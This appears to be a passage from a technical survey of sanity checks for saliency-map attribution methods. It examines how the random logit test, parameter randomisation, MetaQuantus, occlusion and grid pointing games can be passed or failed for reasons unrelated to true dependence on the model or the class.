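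The result doesn't depend on how much the original maps differed. A method could ignore the class and return one fixed map plus an independent error for each class, with each error a ten-thousandth of the map's length. Two such maps have a cosine similarity of 0.99999999. After subtraction, the average similarity for 1,000 classes is −0.001, which looks like an excellent score, although only the errors are left. Rescaling the subtracted maps for display would stretch those errors over the full range of colours.

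Contrastive LRP and contrastive Excitation Backprop set negative values to zero, so the exact formula no longer holds, but the problem remains. If the residues are independent Gaussian noise, their cosine similarity after this step is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, and their Pearson correlation is still about 0. For weighted contrast, the residues can have very different lengths, so the average is fixed only when there are two classes.

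The formula also explains why mean contrast hardly changed the Grad-CAM maps of birds. In an ordinary network, the logit gradients of all classes roughly cancel, so subtracting their average changes little. With the z+ rule, by contrast, the average makes up nearly the whole map.

*CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025) uses projection to make a related correction to Grad-CAM. It finds the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients at the last convolutional layer, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points along this average. The paper tests class sensitivity by measuring the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the maps for the two most likely classes. Of the six methods tested, only CASE had a median overlap significantly below 50% on all four ImageNet networks. Grad-CAM met this threshold on only one.

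This score, too, can improve without any new information. In the simplest case, two classes are each other's only contrast class, and the projection changes the cosine similarity of their gradients from $c$ to $-c$. Two almost identical gradients with a similarity of 0.99 would become almost exact opposites, with a similarity of −0.99.

### A real gain or an amplified residue

A good argument for subtraction is that it removes any component that all logits share, such as the function that Srinivas and Fleuret add. Such a component cannot affect the prediction. Wang and Wang give another argument, based on two-class networks. These networks can have either two outputs with a softmax or a single output that gives the probability of one class. The single output corresponds to the difference between the two logits, so an explanation of that difference doesn't depend on which design the programmer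 chose.

Sixt and colleagues reply that subtraction does not fix the convergence problem. They say contrastive LRP gives results similar to their difference map for the Persian cat and the spaniel. Its values were tiny compared with those of the original maps. They accept that contrastive Excitation Backprop increases class sensitivity, but expect its maps to become insensitive again in a network with more fully connected layers.

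This is because, in the formula for contrastive Excitation Backprop, the subtraction changes the starting signal but not $Z$. If $Z$ had rank 1, $Zu_k$ and $Z\bar u_k$ would be identical and the contrastive map would be zero everywhere. If $Z$ is only close to rank 1, some difference remains, but further layers can also make the differences for separate classes more alike. Suppose the starting differences are $p+q$ for one class and $p-q$ for another, where $p$ and $q$ have equal length and are at right angles. If every layer multiplies $p$ by 0.5 and $q$ by 0.2, the cosine similarity between the two differences rises from 0 to 0.72 after one layer, 0.95 after two and 0.99 after three.

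The pointing-game results show that this doesn't always happen in practice. With GoogleNet, Zhang and colleagues drew their maps at pool2, an early layer, so the signal had already passed back through most of the network, and the contrastive version still found the right object more often. This is good evidence that the contrastive version helps locate objects, but weaker evidence about the fine details within an object, because the z+ rule can preserve how much relevance each position gets while losing the class information in the pattern there.

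The size of the residue before any rescaling is a useful first check. If two maps have equal length and cosine similarity $c$, the length of their difference is $\sqrt{2(1-c)}$ times the length of either map. This factor is 0.14 for a similarity of 0.99 and 0.0014 for 0.999999. A small residue can still be correct, but even slight errors may swamp it.

Williamson and colleagues checked this by dividing the length of each projected gradient by its length before projection. None of 4,774 maps had a ratio below 0.0001. But this cut-off is very lenient. In the two-class case above, the ratio is $\sqrt{1-c^2}$, so the cut-off would flag only gradients with a similarity above 0.999999995. The distribution of the ratios would be more informative than the number below such a cut-off.

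The residue should also be repeatable. A user could check this by recomputing it after a barely visible change to the image, or with higher numerical precision. If the plain maps stay the same but the residues no longer correlate, the subtraction has mostly amplified errors. But a repeatable residue can still come from a flaw in the method.

The residue is more convincing if it predicts what the network does. Removing the pixels that the "cat" residue ranks highest should lower the "cat" logit relative to the "dog" logit, and removing the "dog" residue's top pixels should do the opposite. Wang and Wang's blurring test comes close to this, but they ran it on Grad-CAM and a similar method, which don't have the convergence problem. Gu and colleagues' patch test used contrastive LRP, but only for the true class.

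Any such test needs a control with no class information, such as the plain map multiplied by random errors and then put through the same subtraction. The largest errors would probably fall on the main object, where the plain map is highest, so even this control could pass a test that only measures whether a map finds the object. A contrastive method should clearly outperform the control, either on the difference between two logits or on a network whose correct map is known.

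The pixels highlighted by more class-specific maps don't necessarily have more influence on the prediction. Williamson and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels chosen by each method. On ConvNeXt, masking CASE's pixels lowered the network's confidence significantly more than masking those of two of the five other methods. On DenseNet and ResNet, CASE did about as well as all five. On VGG it did significantly worse than LayerCAM and ScoreCAM, with an average fall in confidence of 0.132 against 0.154 and 0.147. They also write that Grad-CAM++ beat CASE on VGG, but its fall in their table is smaller than CASE's, at 0.102. They suggest that the pixels that distinguish a class may matter less for the network's confidence than strongly activated regions that several classes share.

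## Whether a low similarity score shows dependence on the model

The random logit test changes only the class $k$ in $\Phi(x, f, k)$, so a low similarity score is evidence that the map depends on $k$, but not necessarily that it depends on the model $f$. Subtracting the maps of other classes can lower the score without adding new information about the network, and a program can get a low score without using the network at all.

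### Maps that change with the class but ignore the model

A program could store one picture of random noise for each class name and return it as the attribution map for that class. The maps of any two classes would have a similarity close to 0, so the program would look class-sensitive. It would also look stable, because a user who computed the same map twice would get the same picture, whereas fresh noise would differ each time.

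A program that returns the average training image of each class is less obviously absurd, because its maps come from real data and may resemble the class. But the maps would stay the same if the classifier were replaced with a completely different one, and the program can still pass the test. Suppose images have three pixels and the averages for three classes are (6, 4, 4), (4, 6, 4) and (4, 4, 6). Any two of them have a cosine similarity of 0.94 but a Pearson correlation of −0.5, so the program fails with the first measure and passes with the second. If it first subtracts the average over all classes, the cosine similarity is also −0.5, and the program passes with either measure.

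Ordinary software mistakes can have the same effect. A user might accidentally load an old version of a classifier and compute gradient maps from it. Although these maps would explain the wrong model, they would change with the class, respond to the image and often highlight the right object, and their random logit score would be about as good as that of maps from the correct network.

All of these programs fail the parameter randomisation test, but only if the user keeps the class fixed. A randomised network usually predicts a different class. If the software explains the new class, the stored noise changes too and the program passes.

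### When a different map does prove dependence

The programs with stored pictures use the class label to look up a picture, whereas common attribution methods use it only to select one of the network's outputs. We can therefore write these methods as $\Phi(x, f, k) = \Psi(x, S_k)$, where $S_k$ is the score for class $k$ as the network computes it. If $\Psi$ involves no randomness and gives different maps for $S_t$ and $S_c$ on the same image, its maps must depend on the score function. For the plain gradient, Grad-CAM or occlusion, any difference beyond rounding error therefore proves some dependence on the loaded network.

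But that dependence may be very limited. Suppose a method multiplies the final-layer weights $w_k$ by a fixed random matrix to get a map of the right size. Random projections roughly preserve angles, so the similarity of two maps is close to $\cos(w_t, w_c)$, which is probably near 0 for unrelated ImageNet classes. The method passes the random logit test without using the image or any layer but the last. It also passes the cascading version of parameter randomisation, which begins with the top layer. To detect this, a user would have to randomise a lower layer and leave the last one intact.

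| Method | Random logit test | Randomising from the top down | Randomising only a lower layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| stored noise for each class | passes | fails | fails |
| gradient of the wrong network | passes | fails | fails |
| projection of the final-layer weights | passes | passes | fails |
| gradient of the sum of all logits | fails | passes | passes |

### One mechanism seen twice

When Sixt and colleagues ran both the random logit test and parameter randomisation, the two tests split the methods into the same two groups. For the z+ rule, this agreement provides little independent confirmation.

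Let $C$ be the product of the z+ matrices below the last layer, and $u_k$ the relevance that the last layer passes down for class $k$. The random logit test compares $Cu_t$ with $Cu_c$. Randomising the last layer replaces $u_t$ with another vector $\tilde u_t$ and compares $Cu_t$ with $C\tilde u_t$. Neither test changes $C$, because the activations in the lower layers stay the same. If $C$ has rank 1, all three maps are multiples of the same vector, so a method that fails one test must also fail the other. Cosine similarity convergence is a third version of this experiment, with Gaussian noise in place of $u_t$.

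The two tests also used the same 200 images, similarity measure and software, so a programming error could have affected both. For example, Sixt and colleagues confirmed a bug in the code that Adebayo and colleagues had used in 2018. The bug kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical even when the early layers were random. The original finding that the maps never changed was therefore too strong. The criticism of Guided Backpropagation still holds, because its maps hardly changed in the corrected experiments when the later layers were random.

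Parameter randomisation adds information that the random logit test can't provide once it reaches the convolutional layers, where $C$ changes as well. The maps of the failing group stayed very similar there too, which suggests that the layers nearest the input largely determine their pattern.

A test that works differently would be better confirmation of the split, but ROAR (remove and retrain), the one that Sixt and colleagues discuss, doesn't reproduce it. ROAR deletes the pixels that a method ranks highest, retrains the network from scratch and measures how much accuracy it loses. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation do equally badly on it, worse than a random ranking of the pixels, although both randomisation tests separate them. This doesn't refute the split, because ROAR measures how informative the pixels are for a newly trained network, but it does mean that the agreement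 between the two randomisation tests shouldn't count as two separate pieces of evidence.

### MetaQuantus

Hedström and colleagues introduced this kind of reliability rating with MetaQuantus, an open-source framework for testing the metrics. They can't check directly whether a metric is right because the correct map is unknown, so they check only how its scores respond to disturbances.

They disturb either the image or the network. A disturbance is minor if the predicted class stays the same and disruptive if it changes. For images, they add uniform noise, for example between −0.001 and 0.001 for a minor disturbance and between 0 and 1 for a disruptive one. For networks, they multiply every weight by a random factor centred on 1, with a spread of 0.001 or 2. Each metric then receives four numbers between 0 and 1:

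- the similarity of its scores before and after a minor disturbance, given by the average p-value of a Wilcoxon signed-rank test (a standard test for paired data)
- the change in its scores after a disruptive disturbance, given by one minus that average p-value
- the share of places in its ranking of attribution methods that stay the same after a minor disturbance
- the share of cases in which a disruptive disturbance makes the score worse

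Reliability is the average of the four. A metric that always returns the same scores gets 1, 0, 1 and 0, as Hedström and colleagues confirmed in a check of their own framework, so a useless metric can have a reliability of 0.5. Most metrics also can't reach a reliability of 1. If minor disturbances raise and lower the scores at random, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5, which limits reliability to about 0.875.

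The ImageNet experiment used a ResNet-18, 206 images and three attribution methods, all based on ordinary gradients. The random logit test had a reliability of 0.604, sixth among ten metrics, compared with 0.697 for parameter randomisation. In 2025 Klotz and colleagues obtained almost the same value for the random logit test, 0.60, on satellite images.

The random logit test did best at ranking methods consistently. About 95% of the places in its rankings stayed the same under minor disturbances. It did worst when the weights changed severely. The average p-value was then 0.6, so its scores for the trained network and the altered one were statistically indistinguishable. A low similarity score on ImageNet, at least for these three methods, therefore doesn't show that the network works.

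**What 0.505 counts.** The fourth number, for disruptive changes to the weights, was 0.505. It is a share of all pairs of an image and an attribution method:

$$\frac{1}{N L}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\big(\text{method } j\text{'s score on image } i \text{ gets worse}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $L$ is the number of methods. The score got worse in 50.5% of the pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

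It isn't clear that the score should get worse. Suppose the spread of 2 is a standard deviation. Multiplying the entries of $w_t$ and $w_c$ by independent factors leaves their expected dot product unchanged but makes each vector about $\sqrt{5}$ times longer, so their cosine similarity falls to about a fifth of its original value. A gradient method could then look more class-sensitive on the perturbed network than on the trained one. The lower layers change too, so this is only part of the calculation, but it suggests that 0.505 doesn't necessarily indicate a defect in the test. Hedström and colleagues say they don't expect this number to approach 1 in practice.

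By default, the formula treats a lower score as worse, but a lower similarity is better for both randomisation metrics, so the comparison has to be inverted. Hedström and colleagues state that they invert it for some metrics and give the robustness metrics as an example, but they don't name the randomisation metrics. If they didn't invert it for these, the correct share for the random logit test on ImageNet is 0.495 instead of 0.505, ignoring ties, which makes no important difference.

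The direction of the comparison matters more for the smaller datasets in their appendix: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of digits pasted onto photographs. These experiments used six attribution methods. The last two columns below show the reliability recalculated assuming the comparison was made in the wrong direction for both metrics.

| Dataset | Share of pairs that got worse (random logit, weights) | Random logit | Parameter randomisation | Random logit, recalculated | Parameter randomisation, recalculated |
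|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.505 | 0.604 | 0.697 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| MNIST | 0.562 | 0.666 | 0.583 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.677 | 0.689 | 0.570 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| digits on photographs | 0.606 | 0.713 | 0.657 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

In the published figures, the random logit test is more reliable than parameter randomisation on all three small datasets and less reliable on ImageNet. After the recalculation, it is clearly more reliable only on MNIST. So which metric is more reliable depends on the dataset and, for two of the small datasets, also on a detail of the code.

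The published standard deviations don't settle the order either. When the weights were changed, the three repetitions of the random logit test gave results identical to three decimal places on all four datasets, so they were probably not independent runs.

Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable metric may still fail to measure what it is supposed to measure. An extreme example is a metric that reports only the brightness of the photograph and counts darker as better. Slight noise barely changes its score, adding noise between 0 and 1 always worsens it, and its ranking of attribution methods never changes because they all tie. Its reliability on the image test would be close to 0.875, although it does not use the attribution maps.

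None of the experiments with the random logit test included Guided Backpropagation or the z+ rule, so they also don't show how reliably the test distinguishes class-blind methods from class-sensitive ones, which is what people mainly use it for.

### Occlusion ranks the methods differently

Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants did better than gradient-based methods when Binder and colleagues blurred the regions that each map ranked highest. They tested three networks (ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0) on the first 1,000 ImageNet validation images and blurred 30 regions per image. Blurring removes texture but keeps the colours, so the result looks less artificial than a photograph with grey squares.

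The order was roughly reversed under parameter randomisation. Binder and colleagues attribute this partly to noise in the gradient maps and partly to features of the network that survive randomisation.

Skip connections are one such feature. They carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolution near the top of a ResNet-34, the network's 1,000 logits remained clearly correlated with their original values. The model had changed little, so a faithful map should have changed little too. This objection doesn't apply to the random logit test, which compares maps for two learned outputs of an intact network.

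However, the occlusion result doesn't show that the methods that fail the random logit test are class-specific. Occlusion tests only explanations of the predicted class, so it doesn't penalize a map that marks the main object regardless of class. The blurred regions were 8 or 15 pixels wide and covered at most 13% of a 224-by-224-pixel image, so all of them could fall on that object.

Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion is an imperfect criterion, because it makes the image less realistic and the outcome depends on how the pixels are altered. Parameter randomisation has a similar problem because it alters the network. The random logit test avoids both problems because it changes neither the photograph nor the network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) discusses conflicts between such criteria, which remain unresolved.

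### How the task affects the result

A good method can also fail a sanity check because of the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) gives MNIST as the clearest example. The digit is the only object in each image, so a correct map of the trained network highlights it, and a map of a random network may well highlight it too. The two maps are then similar, but the attribution method may not be at fault.

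They describe this as confounding. The task determines both which images the user tests and what the trained network has learned, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the task. Their remedy is to average over several tasks $\tau$ that could have produced the image:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_\tau \Pr(\tau \mid x)\,\big[\Phi(x, f_\tau) - \Phi(x, \tilde f)\big]$$

where $f_\tau$ is a network trained on task $\tau$ and $\tilde f$ is a random one. A method passes if $\Lambda(x)$ is clearly different from zero.

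They then designed tasks for which the right map differs from what a random network would highlight. In one, they erased the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which digits were incomplete. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit, both with 99% accuracy. A third task used pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso next to a baboon, where only one of the two determined the label. A ResNet-18 was about 77% accurate on this task.

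Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed every time. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the trained networks differed visibly from its maps for random networks, and in the espresso example it highlighted only the espresso. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that parameter randomisation gives no reason to prefer the gradient to Guided Backpropagation. They judged the maps by eye on a limited number of examples, and their criterion is lenient because a method needs only one suitable task to pass. An edge detector would still fail, because its output does not depend on what the network has learned.

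These findings are compatible with the random logit results. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks that differed in every layer, while critics of Guided Backpropagation say it ignores the last layers. In the espresso example, they explained only the true label. The network had learned to ignore the baboon, so a map for "banana", another of the five possible labels, might have highlighted the espresso just as strongly. Guided Backpropagation could therefore pass their test on this task and still fail the random logit test.

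Kokhlikyan and colleagues show that the type of data also matters. They computed Integrated Gradients with and without its final multiplication by $x - x'$ while randomising the network from the top down. On images, using an Inception network, SSIM was only about half as high without the multiplication as with it, but Spearman's correlation fell to about 0 for both versions as soon as the last layer was random. The multiplication therefore seems to make the method insensitive to the model when similarity is measured by SSIM, though it hardly affects the rank correlation.

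The text experiments used BERT, a language model, trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. After randomisation, the median cosine similarity was near 0 for both versions. Each word has hundreds of internal values, and much of the input's structure cancels out when their importance is summed into one number per word. Individual scores are harder to trust. One of the sentences has only seven tokens, and the cosine similarity between two unrelated seven-value maps has a standard deviation of about 0.38.

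A random logit test on this classifier would also have a problem because, with only two classes, a faithful method may necessarily give a similarity of −1. For networks with more classes, running the test with and without the multiplication is an easy way to see how much of the score comes from the input.

### Grids with a partly known answer

Some tests avoid the missing ground truth by constructing images for which part of the correct answer is known. One of them, the grid pointing game, uses photo grids like those of Walter and colleagues. If $A^+(p)$ is the positive importance of pixel $p$, the score for the photograph $x_i$ that shows the explained class is

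$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p\in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_j \sum_{p\in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

A perfect map scores 1. On a two-by-two grid, the program with stored noise would average only 0.25, so it would fail the grid test even though it passes the random logit test. Gradient maps of the wrong network could still score well on the grid.

The grid has its own weakness. Rao, Böhle and Schiele, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022), show a grid with two breeds of dog in opposite corners. The network had recognised each photograph on its own with at least 99% confidence, but in the grid, features of one dog also raised the logit for the other's breed. A map that marks both dogs loses points even though it may be correct.

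They therefore disconnected the photographs. In their DiFull setting, each photograph passes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own classification head, the part of the network that turns features into class scores. No pixel outside a photograph can affect that photograph's score, so any importance a method assigns to those pixels is certainly wrong. A milder version, DiPart, keeps the separate heads but lets each one receive some information from across the borders. In both settings, the top-left and bottom-right photographs show the same class, to test whether a method marks everything that looks like the class or only what the network used.

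Rao and colleagues generated 2,000 maps for each setting with VGG11 and ResNet-18. All the gradient-based methods, including Guided Backpropagation, were nearly perfect on DiFull, since the gradient with respect to a disconnected pixel is exactly zero. Each head is connected to only one photograph, so a method can ignore the class and still score perfectly, which means DiFull does not test class sensitivity.

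Grad-CAM failed differently, by marking both photographs of the repeated class although only one could influence the class score. Suppose a channel responds equally to two butterflies, with activations of (1, 0, 0, 1) in the four quarters, and the gradient is (1, 0, 0, 0) because only the top-left quarter is connected. Grad-CAM averages the gradient to 0.25 and multiplies every activation by it, which gives (0.25, 0, 0, 0.25) and a score of 0.5. Layer-CAM, a variant that multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position, gives (1, 0, 0, 0) and a score of 1. Layer-CAM also avoided this problem in the experiments.

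Grad-CAM is among the most class-sensitive methods by almost every measure, so this result is good evidence that a map can be specific to the class and still mark pixels that had no effect. It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Rao and colleagues concede that DiFull is an artificial construction. In an ordinary ResNet, the last layer averages each channel over the whole image, so both butterflies do raise the score.

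They also found that the choice of layer explains much of Grad-CAM's advantage. On the ordinary grid, the gradient-based methods put nearly as much positive importance outside the right photograph as inside it when applied to the pixels. When applied to the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM is, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input localised about as well as Grad-CAM. Comparing the random logit score of Grad-CAM at the last layer with that of a gradient method at the pixels likewise confounds the method with how much of the network it has to explain.

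Rao and colleagues' experiments with blurred maps help to separate noise from dependence on the class. Blurring Integrated Gradients maps with a Gaussian filter greatly improved localisation on the grid, and on VGG11 the maps blurred with the widest filter localised better than Grad-CAM's. If the low similarity between such maps came only from noise, the blurred maps would not have pointed to the right photograph. For gradient times input, blurring helped on VGG11 but not on ResNet-18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, a step that recentres the values between layers. They think this step scrambles the signs of the contributions. A low random logit score for gradient times input may therefore be weaker evidence of dependence on the class in networks with batch normalisation.

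Their later paper extended the tests to seven networks, with similar trends, and added LRP. Rao and colleagues found LRP nearly perfect on DiFull, but pointed out that someone could rewrite the network, without changing its outputs, so that relevance leaks into disconnected regions. For example, if a neuron receives two added copies of a signal from another photograph, with weights 5 and −5, the copies cancel and the signal has no effect. But the z+ rule drops the negative copy and sends relevance back along the positive one.

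The grids determine only which photograph a map should highlight. Rao and colleagues note that the correct distribution of importance within that photograph remains unknown, so a map could score 1 and still highlight the wrong part of the butterfly.
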